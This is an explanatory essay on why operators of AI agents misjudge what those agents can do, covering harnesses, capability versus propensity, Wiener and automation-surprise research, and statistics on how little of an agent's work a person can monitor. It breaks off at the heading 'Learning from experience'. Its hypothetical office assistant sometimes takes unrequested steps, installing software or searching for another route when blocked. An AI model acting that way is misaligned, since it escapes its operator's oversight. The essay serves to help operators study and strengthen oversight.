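# How operators lose track of what AI agents can do, and how they can find out before granting autonomy

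## What an operator needs to know about an agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act over many steps, such as running code, searching files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns an answer, an agent can carry out a whole task, such as reading a folder, filling in a spreadsheet and emailing it to an accountant. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it tools and permissions, and is responsible for what it does. Operators must decide how much autonomy to give an agent, meaning how far it may act without a person approving or watching each step. To decide this, they need to know what the agent can do, but their knowledge is often incomplete. They seldom train the model themselves, may receive a new version at short notice, and will have tried only a fraction of what the tools allow.

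Suppose the office manager of a twelve-person firm sets up an assistant agent to file invoices, answer routine questions from suppliers and draw up a monthly spending table. She connects it to the firm's mailbox, its shared file storage and a code runner, a tool that executes short programs.

This assistant's model only takes in and produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, has to open the mailbox. At each step, the harness gives the model its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the history of the task so far. The model's reply may contain a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for messages from a certain supplier. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the history and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no request or the harness stops the run, say after fifty steps.

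*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, writes this down as a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T). C selects what the model sees, U carries out its actions and updates the state of the task, and T determines when to stop. An agent is then the pair (m, h) of a model and a harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a test in words. A harness runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; it offers tools; it manages the context, meaning the text in front of the model at a given step; and it includes at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A rule in the office assistant's software that blocks any message to more than twenty recipients would be such a control. A sentence in its instructions asking it not to send mass mail would not. (Programmers also use "harness" for software that runs tests, and some call an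 agent's harness its "scaffold".)

### Capability, propensity, reliability and permissions

Suppose the office manager wonders whether she can leave the assistant to deal with late invoices while she is on holiday. She may lack several different kinds of information.

One is capability, meaning what the agent can do under some realistic conditions, whether or not it usually does it. An example is whether the office manager's assistant can match a payment to an invoice when the supplier has mistyped the reference. Definitions of capability differ mainly over the conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses ideal conditions, with ample resources and the best possible elicitation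 (the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test), and adds that the result may be very different from what the system can do in realistic ones. The ideal-conditions definition suits someone who asks what a model could do in anybody's hands. It doesn't suit the office manager, because no specialist team is going to spend a month on her assistant. She needs to know what it could do in ordinary use, with the tools it has, if a message happened to be worded unusually.

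Realistic conditions can include unusual ones. If the assistant can do something only when an email contains a particular kind of request, it can still do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is using it successfully. An operator sees performance and has to infer competence from it. A single failure is weak evidence that the assistant lacks a capability, because it may have botched Monday's table only for want of a column heading.

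Propensity is how likely an agent is to do something it is capable of. The assistant can delete files, and its propensities affect whether it deletes the oldest ones when storage is full or stops to ask. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A bad tendency can look like a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain age or gender. Its schedules are unfair or inefficient, although it could produce the best one if age and gender were not factors. An operator who looked only at the schedules might well conclude that the system was poor at scheduling and pay for a stronger model, which might not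 help.

The two properties also have different shapes. In standard test theory the chance of success on a task rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the change around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

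P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the band in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak to 1. As θ increases, the chance of success rises, peaks and then falls. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a one-half chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An agent that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and one that is not averse enough takes the chance at $500. For the office assistant, θ is how readily it interrupts with a question. If it never asks, it files doubtful invoices as sound ones, and if it asks about every line, the office manager has to do the job herself.

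Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the arithmetic. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has a chance of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Which figure matters depends on the job. The 42% matters for replies to suppliers, because every reply goes out, and the 98% matters for drafts from which a person picks the best.

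Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They include consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change (a tool times out, or a database returns its columns in another order), predictability (the agent's stated confidence matches its results), and a limit on how bad its failures are. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability. Their score for consistency of outcome on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This distinction is useful because an operator can plan around a task the agent always fails more easily than one it fails half the time.

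Permissions are what the agent's accounts, passwords and settings let it reach and change. *The Loss of Control Playbook* separates them from affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available. The mail tool is an affordance, while the right to send mail rather than only save drafts is a permission. An operator can open the settings and read which permissions she has granted, but she usually hasn't seen everything they let the agent reach. For example, the settings may list a storage drive without showing that it holds a folder of salaries that a former colleague once shared with the whole firm.

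Autonomy is of another kind, since the operator chooses it where she has to find the others out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers can set it separately from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while an agent with nothing but a calculator may run all day unattended. (They sort autonomy into five levels, and call the user at the lowest one an "operator", someone who steers the work by hand. The office manager is the assistant's operator in the wider sense even when nobody is steering.)

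### Model, harness and tools as one unit

All of this applies to the whole agent, and the model is only part of it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which an engineering series from the software company LangChain had popularised earlier that year. Anthropic's guide applies the same idea to testing, where evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered records, pairs nine models with five harnesses and counts each of the 45 combinations as a separate system.

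The supplier's description of a model covers only one component of the agent an operator runs. A published score from someone else's harness is a score for a different agent. For instance, a harness that trims old messages to save space may, at step forty, drop an instruction the model received at step three.

Tools have a more visible effect on what an agent can do. With only mail and storage, the office assistant can read, file and write. With the code runner, it can also compare three thousand invoices with a bank statement, or generate a separate letter for each of four hundred clients. A tool description that reads "runs Python code" mentions neither task. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, recommends that organisations analyse an agent by its capabilities rather than tool by tool, because a single connector to the code-hosting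 service GitHub can both read proposed changes and commit new code. A code runner is the extreme case because an agent can use it to make new tools. An agent can also combine tools. It can use three tools singly, in pairs or all together, which makes seven combinations, and a fourth tool raises the number to fifteen, without counting differences in order or purpose.

Access to a password can expand what an agent can do as much as a new tool can. Suppose a colleague saves a document in the shared storage that contains the login for the firm's online accounting service. If the code runner can reach the internet, the assistant may now be able to log in and issue a payment, even though the model and harness are the same and the office manager hasn't changed any settings. To find out whether the assistant has this ability, she has to know both what is in the storage and whether the code runner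 has an internet connection.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that a user should be able to answer about an agent, including what information it has access to, whether it can make permanent changes, whether someone can interrupt it without side effects, and whether its code can reach the internet or run with elevated privileges. A list of tools is not enough to answer them, because the user also needs to know the conditions under which the agent can do something. For example, an agent that browses the web through one tool may have no connection from its command line. Bansal and colleagues doubt that anyone could write out every capability in the appropriate detail. Any list the operator does write will also go out of date, since updates change what the agent can do.

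### Capability surprise

A capability surprise occurs when an agent does something its operator did not know it could do, even if the firm that built the model did know. This differs from what Bengio and colleagues call emergent capabilities, which arise unexpectedly during a model's training and are hard to predict even with full information about that training. A capability surprise can be harmless, as when an assistant spots a tax error nobody had asked it to look for.

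Some surprises come from misjudging an agent's propensities or permissions rather than its capabilities. If the office manager knew that the assistant could delete files, and it deletes some at a bad moment, she has misjudged a propensity. If it opens a folder that she believed was closed to it, she has misjudged its permissions. These categories can overlap. In the case of the stray password, the model could already log in to websites, and the document gave it a password to use. One could call the resulting payment a surprise about permissions or about capability, and a careful operator would want to look into both.

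Some abilities surprise an operator because nobody tested for them. The assistant could have translated a Portuguese contract on its first day, but none came in until the autumn. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A mailbox that anyone can write to is one such setting. More testing will reduce the number of unknown abilities but will not eliminate them.

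Other abilities come with a new model or a new tool. In March the office manager tests whether the assistant can alter the macros (small built-in programs) in an old spreadsheet. It cannot, so she leaves it with access to the folder. In June the supplier replaces the model, and the assistant can now alter them. Her test was sound, and her conclusion was correct until June. But nothing prompted her to repeat the test, and she had no record of which model, harness and tools the result applied to.

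In other cases, the evidence was already in the records. Many harnesses keep a transcript, which Anthropic defines as the complete record of a run, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Suppose that in April the assistant met a compressed file it could not open, so it wrote a program to unpack it and installed extra software in the process. The transcript contains every step, but the office manager saw only the finished table and was pleased with it. She would have learned no more from another test than from reading the transcript. Reading transcripts is slow, though, and while Anthropic recommends it for building a sense of how agents fail, it concedes that the practice does not scale. An ability can also move from one of these situations to another. For example, it might arrive with a new model in June and then appear in transcripts that nobody reads until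 December.

An operator who overestimates an agent gives it work it cannot do, and may not notice because people tend to rely on automated systems without checking their output carefully enough (automation bias). An operator who underestimates an agent keeps people busy with work it would have done well. Underestimating an agent can also leave it with too much access, because operators choose precautions based on what they believe it can do. For example, an office manager who thinks the assistant could never log in to a website sees no reason to remove passwords from shared storage.

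An operator can make both errors about the same agent. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at one that seems simpler. The office manager may overrate the assistant's grasp of sales tax because its emails on the subject read well, and underrate what it can do with the code runner because she has never written a program. Advice to trust the assistant more, or to trust it less, would correct one of her mistakes and make the other worse.

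## Theory: why understanding falls behind action

An operator could learn a great deal about her agent by watching it long enough, but the agent keeps working while she watches, and its supplier may replace the model before she has finished. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the first problem more than sixty years ago, when learning machines played checkers.

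### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that a machine can produce things nobody put into it. People who deny this tend to conclude that the maker always controls the machine, since he can step in at any time and change its course. Wiener's counterexample is a checkers program that adjusts its strategy using a record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics he might not have foreseen.

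Wiener then grants his opponents that people may always be able to understand what a machine is doing, sooner or later. But he argues that nothing guarantees they will understand it in less time than the machine takes to do it. Machines do a limited range of tasks far faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine has done until long after it finishes, when criticism can no longer prevent harm. He concludes that our understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance. His example is a driver who hits a wall before he can react to what he has seen.

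Wiener argues that because people act on feedback, an off switch doesn't help someone who lacks the information to consider using it. When a machine works through its data faster than we can follow, he writes, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compares this lack of feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he gets no sense of his own position.

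In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone could have counted the bottles as they were made, but the owner learned too late that nobody was buying them, so the machine's speed was only part of the problem. Similarly, the office manager might read every message her assistant sends in April and discover only in June, from her bank balance, that it has been agreeing to worse payment terms.

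The argument depends on two further conditions. The first is that the operator can't predict what the machine will do. A printing press turns out thousands of sheets an hour, but nobody has to read each one, because the next sheet will be like the last. The second is that mistakes are hard to undo, and Wiener writes of action that is "fast and irrevocable". An office manager can move a misfiled invoice back next week, but if the assistant sends a wrong price to four hundred clients, understanding the mistake next week is not much use.

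Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we want. A more modest conclusion for operators is that they should also find out what an agent can do before it runs at full speed. Wiener offered no measurements of how badly people keep up, but psychologists who studied people in charge of automatic equipment did.

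### Pilots and plant operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considers an operator who monitors an automated industrial plant and has to step in when the automatic system goes wrong. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she notes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over in a hurry is also hard. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act at once can't do this.

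Bainbridge also argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. People can monitor it only at what she calls a "meta-level", by judging whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if a firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person monitoring it has no good basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task. That seems too strong for some jobs, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The office manager can confirm that a spending table adds up, even though she could not have produced it in four seconds. But if the assistant picks out the invoices that look fraudulent from a pile of three thousand, she would have to go through the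 pile herself to know whether it had missed any.

Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited these problems through case studies from three fields. It found that the ironies had persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable, and that new ones had appeared. In cloud computing, for example, computing power had become so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures, which can make systems less dependable.

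Aviation researchers studied a closely related problem called automation surprises, in which a crew is surprised by something the autoflight system does or fails to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on their own studies of pilots as well as surveys and incident data. A surprise begins with a gap between what the crew believes the system is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do, for example because a pilot made a wrong entry or the system changed mode on its own. Crews generally notice the gap from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover.

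Woods and Sarter found that a system is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, when they do not fully understand how it works in different situations, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The office assistant meets all three conditions. It may take fifty steps on one instruction, the office manager has barely explored its code runner, and she usually looks only at the finished table.

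A pilot surprised by an autoflight system may know that a mode exists without realising that it is switched on, so an automation surprise is not always a capability surprise. But an autoflight system's modes, though limited in number, can still be too many to learn. Training staff told Woods and Sarter that they taught crews some basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job. The operator of an agent that can run code has no complete list of its capabilities to learn from.

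In aviation, most of these breakdowns had no significant consequences, and serious accidents of this kind were rare. Woods and Sarter largely credit the expertise of flight crews, who develop their own ways of working around awkward equipment. They add that several things usually have to go wrong together for an accident to happen. It's doubtful how far this carries over to an office, where the operator has had no training on her agent and no simulator to practise in. Even in aviation, Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still described automation surprises as a significant safety concern. He found researchers divided between explanations based on the individual's thinking and those based on how people and machines make sense of a situation together.

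### How much of the work a person can read

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, remark that our ability to interpret data has not kept pace with our ability to generate it. An operator of AI agents can work out how large this gap is.

Suppose the office manager is pleased with her assistant and sets up five more, and each of the six takes 200 actions an hour, where an action is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. Together they take 1,200 actions an hour. If she reads one action a minute and does nothing else, she reads 60 an hour, or 5% of the total. The firm would need twenty people reading at her speed to cover everything, which would defeat the purpose of having agents.

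In general, if a person reads r actions an hour and N agents each take a actions an hour, the share she reads is r/(N × a). Faster agents reduce this share just as more agents do. If each of the six agents doubles its speed, she reads 2.5% of their actions. If they also work through the night while she still reads for eight hours, she reads less than 1%.

Even one agent works faster than she can read. An hour of its work takes her three hours and twenty minutes to read. If she starts when the agent starts and reads everything in order, she reaches the last action of an eight-hour day more than eighteen hours after the agent took it. This is the delay Wiener described, and it grows as long as the agent keeps working.

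She could make the agents wait for her approval before each action, but they would then take 60 actions an hour in total and be idle 95% of the time. The approval experiment in the next section examines whether people absorb what they approve.

She could also have a program write summaries, or raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, but asked who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working properly. Capability surprises are also hard to catch with alarms because someone has to decide what should set them off, and the office manager can't easily describe an ability she doesn't know about. Summaries have a similar weakness because their writer leaves out whatever seems routine. When the assistant installed extra software to open a compressed file, a summary might have accurately read "opened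 the supplier's attachment" without mentioning the installation.

### What a new model does to old observations

What the office manager learns by reading describes her current agent. Some of it stops being true when her supplier replaces the model, and developers have been improving models faster than before.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

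The main published measurement comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike handling a supplier's ambiguous email. The estimate probably rests on further evidence, which may be good, but operators can't examine it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

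Suppose findings about an agent stayed useful for a year at the old pace of progress. If findings go out of date in proportion to progress in capability, they would stay useful for about nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice the pace, and four months at three times. This is only a rough guide, because operators use released models, and each release brings several months of progress at once. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one large jump and otherwise no change of pace. For the office manager, a jump is in some ways worse than a steady climb, because sound findings can go out of date within a day.

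Findings about what an agent can do usually last longer than findings about what it can't do. If the assistant could match payments to invoices in March, its successor probably can too, though this is worth checking. But the assistant couldn't alter the old spreadsheet's macros until the June update. Findings about what an agent tends to do may go out of date in either direction, since a new model might ask more or fewer questions than the old one.

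Wiener observed that a chess player can learn an opponent's habits from past games, but also has to judge how much of that record still applies, because advances in chess theory make older games less important. He thought the problem would be worse in war, where techniques would change radically before anyone had gathered enough experience to program a machine with it.

### What watching can establish

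Suppose the model stays the same for a while, and the office manager reads 300 randomly chosen actions without being surprised by any of them. She may reasonably feel reassured, and she can use statistics to work out how reassured she should be.

Let p be the share of all actions that would surprise her. If the actions are independent, the chance of reading n of them without a surprise is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, she sets this chance equal to 5%:

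(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the shortcut is called the "rule of three". With n = 300 it gives 1%, so she can rule out rates above 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. If one action in a hundred were surprising, she would still have about a 5% chance of reading 300 without meeting one. Her six agents take nearly 10,000 actions a day, so after five hours of reading without a surprise, she still can't rule out about 100 surprising actions a day.

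| Actions read without a surprise | Reading time at 60 an hour | Highest rate still plausible | Surprises a day at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. But lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as much reading, and when a new model arrives she has to start again at the top of the table. If her supplier replaces the model every thirteen weeks and she reads for an hour each working day, she gets through 3,900 actions before the change. She can then say only that there are no more than about eight surprises a day. If the supplier replaces the model twice as often, that limit rises to about fifteen.

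The rule of three uses only the fact that no surprise occurred. A record of ordinary work contains other useful information, because its variety indicates how much she has not seen yet. Alan Turing devised a way to use this during his wartime code-breaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose she sorts 1,000 actions into kinds, such as "searches the mailbox for a supplier" or "renames a file", and finds that 40 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next action is of a kind she hasn't seen is

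(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of actions) = 40/1,000 = 4%

This works because 40 of the 1,000 actions are each the only one of their kind in the record, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. An action picked at random from the 1,000 therefore has a 4% chance of being new compared with the rest. Tomorrow's action is in much the same position, so its chance of being new is also about 4%. At that rate, roughly 400 of the next 10,000 actions will be of kinds missing from her record, though many of the 400 will repeat one another.

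Most of those actions will be unimportant, such as converting a currency for the first time. The estimate also depends on how she sorts actions into kinds. If "sends an email" is a single kind, very few kinds will appear only once. If every combination of recipient and subject is its own kind, nearly all of them will, and the estimate will approach 100%. She should sort by what matters to her, for example by whether a message leaves the firm. The harness can do the counting, since it already records every tool call. It can cover all 1,200 actions an hour, although a crude count will put every program the assistant runs under the single heading "runs code".

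Both calculations assume that the actions are independent, that the agent and its circumstances stay the same, and that the reader recognises a surprise when she sees one. Agents and their operators break all three assumptions.

An agent's actions are steps in a task, and what it does at step thirty depends on the twenty-nine steps before it. If the 300 actions come from six runs of fifty steps, the office manager may have something closer to six independent observations than to 300. If none of the six runs contains a surprise, the manager can rule out only surprise rates above about 39% of runs.

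Circumstances also change, and an agent may behave differently when something blocks it than when its tools work. It may search for another route, as several of the incident reports discussed later illustrate. Suppose that a login fails or a file is missing before one action in a hundred. Her 300 actions then include about three that followed an obstacle. Even if all three were uneventful, the true rate of surprises after obstacles could be as high as 63%. She can therefore see a month of smooth operation and still know almost nothing about how the agent behaves when it is blocked. Outsiders can also change the circumstances on purpose, since anyone can write to the assistant's mailbox.

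If the reader recognises only half of the surprising actions in front of her, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance suggests that she may recognise fewer than half after half an hour of reading routine file searches.

### Combinations of tools

Since watching an agent leaves so many questions unanswered, an operator might prefer to test its tools systematically. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult, especially since the order of use often matters. For example, an agent that reads the salary file can disclose someone's salary in an email it sends afterward, but not in one it sent before.

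If an agent has 20 tools and can use the same one more than once, there are 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of tools and 20⁵ = 3,200,000 ordered sequences of five. The office manager's six agents get through 240 sequences of five an hour, so they would need about a year and a half of continuous work to try them all, even if they never repeated one. But nine well-planned runs of fifty steps can cover all 400 pairs, because each run contains forty-nine pairs of consecutive steps.

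Software engineers use this difference in combinatorial testing. In ordinary software, most faults depend on one setting or a combination of two, and progressively fewer depend on three, four or more. A set of tests that covers every pair of settings will therefore find most of the faults, and needs far fewer tests than there are combinations of settings.

The case of the stray password, in which the assistant became able to issue a payment, illustrates both the method and its limits. Three conditions matter, and each is either true or false. The shared storage contains the password, the code runner can read the storage, and the code runner can reach the internet. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

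| Test | Password in storage | Code runner can read storage | Code runner can reach the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. Yet none of the four tests makes all three conditions true, which is the only case in which the assistant can log in and pay someone. A different set of four tests, with either one or all three conditions true, would have caught this, but a tester who cared only about pairs would have no reason to prefer it. She can run all eight possible tests for three conditions, but she can't run every test for thirty, so she has to decide how many conditions a dangerous combination is likely to need. Experience with ordinary software offers some guidance, but an agent deliberately combines tools to get a job done, so it may reach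 long combinations more often than accident would.

An agent is also harder to test than ordinary software because it chooses its own next step, so the tester can't control which tools it uses just by choosing the inputs. The office manager can set a task that seems to need the mailbox and then the calendar, but the assistant may solve it with a program instead. If she writes a script that calls the tools in a fixed order, she can test that sequence, but she leaves out the model, which is much of what she wanted to test.

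Counting pairs of tools works poorly when a tool is open-ended. In the figure of 400 pairs, the code runner counts as one tool out of twenty, just like the calendar, even though it can do whatever someone can write a program for and the calendar can do only a few things. There are more than 10¹⁹⁷ strings of a hundred keyboard characters, and although hardly any of them are working programs, nobody could test even a tiny fraction of those that are. A test in which the assistant runs some harmless code after reading an email counts as covering the pair "mailbox, code runner", but it provides little evidence about what other code the assistant might run.

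Writing about how machines could counteract human error, Bainbridge recommended that designers check the effects of actions wherever the exact sequence doesn't matter, because checking effects requires no assumption about the strategy behind them. An operator can treat a code runner the same way, by considering whether a program reads the shared storage, changes files, connects to the internet, installs software or starts other programs. Those five effects make 32 combinations, which is manageable. The harness can also block some of them outright. If the code runner has no internet connection, the office manager doesn't need to wonder which programs might use it to log in to the accounting service. Grouping programs by effect does lose detail, because "connects to the internet" covers both looking up an exchange rate and uploading the client list.

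### Whether coarse knowledge is enough

A practical operator may object that she doesn't need all this, because an agent shouldn't require more oversight than an employee. The head of a firm doesn't read her employees' emails or list everything they could do with a telephone. She has a general idea of their abilities, looks at a sample of their work and steps in when something seems wrong.

The objection is right about common behaviour. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the share of the whole it covers. If the assistants misfile one invoice in ten, a random sample of 480 filings will put the rate at 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points, whether they filed ten thousand invoices or a million. Reading 5% of the actions is therefore enough to learn how the agents usually behave, and may also be enough to catch mistakes the firm can correct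 afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare actions. If an agent does something once, a reader who samples 5% of its actions has a 5% chance of seeing it. The agent has to do it 59 times before the reader has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The office manager can tolerate 59 misfiled invoices but not 59 payments to the wrong account, and one large payment would be enough to do serious damage. Even if her sample includes that payment, she reads about it after the money has gone.

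The comparison with employees also leaves out how much an employer already knows. After a lifetime among people, she has a fair idea of what a bookkeeper can do in an afternoon. He won't write four hundred different letters in a morning, and his abilities won't change overnight while his access stays the same. An agent's operator has to acquire this background knowledge, and perhaps acquire it again after the next update.

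A better version of the objection is that she should sample unevenly. Most actions only read or search. Suppose that 2% of the 9,600 daily actions send something outside the firm, delete something or spend money. She could read those 192 actions in a little over three hours, or hold them for approval, and glance only occasionally at the rest. She could then make do with a rough knowledge of the agents' routine work.

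But to choose that 2%, she has to know which actions can have serious effects. This is fairly easy for the mail tool and the payment system. The effects of a call to the code runner depend on what the program does and what it can reach, and a list of tool names doesn't show whether the call adds up a column of figures or logs in with a stray password.

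## Experiments and interviews: what people believe about an agent

An operator decides which of her agent's actions to watch based on her mental model of it, which is her picture of what it can do, where it goes wrong and what it will do next. Researchers call a mental model miscalibrated when the operator's confidence doesn't match the agent's record. If the office manager thinks her assistant files nine invoices in ten correctly, she is overconfident if it files six correctly and underconfident if it files all ten. Most experiments measure beliefs about accuracy, because researchers can check those against a count of right answers. Few experiments measure what people think an agent could do that they have never seen it do, so much of the evidence is only indirectly about capability surprises.

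### Guessing from a few answers

Nobody can try an AI system on every task, so people try it on a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people recruited through an online survey platform how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Each person then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks that covered subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

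For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. By its estimates, people revise their beliefs 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

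People who generalise predictably can still be wrong. In one case, people who saw the model Llama 2 solve a problem about income and saving became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

Because of such errors, a better system can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two systems that do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which most people would expect to be easier. The second system does at least as well as the first on every question. But someone who sees how good it is may give it all three kinds of question, and if these are equally common, a third of the answers will be wrong, whereas someone who uses the first system only for arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

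To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person would use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

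Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the eight models' scores differ by only about one percentage point at the 99% threshold. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so it roughly equals people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. People therefore gave each model, on average, a better than 60% chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong. This is an estimate, because BERT supplied the beliefs used in the comparison. The survey also used short exam questions and let people observe only one answer, while an operator sees many answers and whole tasks.

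Five years earlier, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a system changes after a user has formed an accurate picture of it. They call an update compatible if it fits the user's earlier experience, meaning that the new version still gets right what the old one got right.

Suppose the office manager's assistant files 80 of every 100 invoices correctly, and the 20 it gets wrong are all in foreign currencies. The manager has learned this, so she checks the foreign invoices and catches every error. After an update, the assistant files 90 correctly, but the 10 it gets wrong are domestic. She still checks only the foreign invoices, so 10 errors get through, and the firm's accounts are worse even though the assistant is more accurate. The new version correctly files only 70 of the 80 invoices that the old one got right, so the update is 87.5%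 compatible.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a method that specifically penalises new errors, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this by fitting the penalty to individual users. Choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely. The "users" were categories of people in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so the test did not measure how real people would respond.

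This work concerned classifiers, where an update changes which cases the system gets wrong. An update to an agent can also change what the agent can do, as when the office manager's assistant became able to alter spreadsheet macros. Penalizing new errors would not help her notice that change, because altering a macro correctly isn't an error.

### Learning from experience

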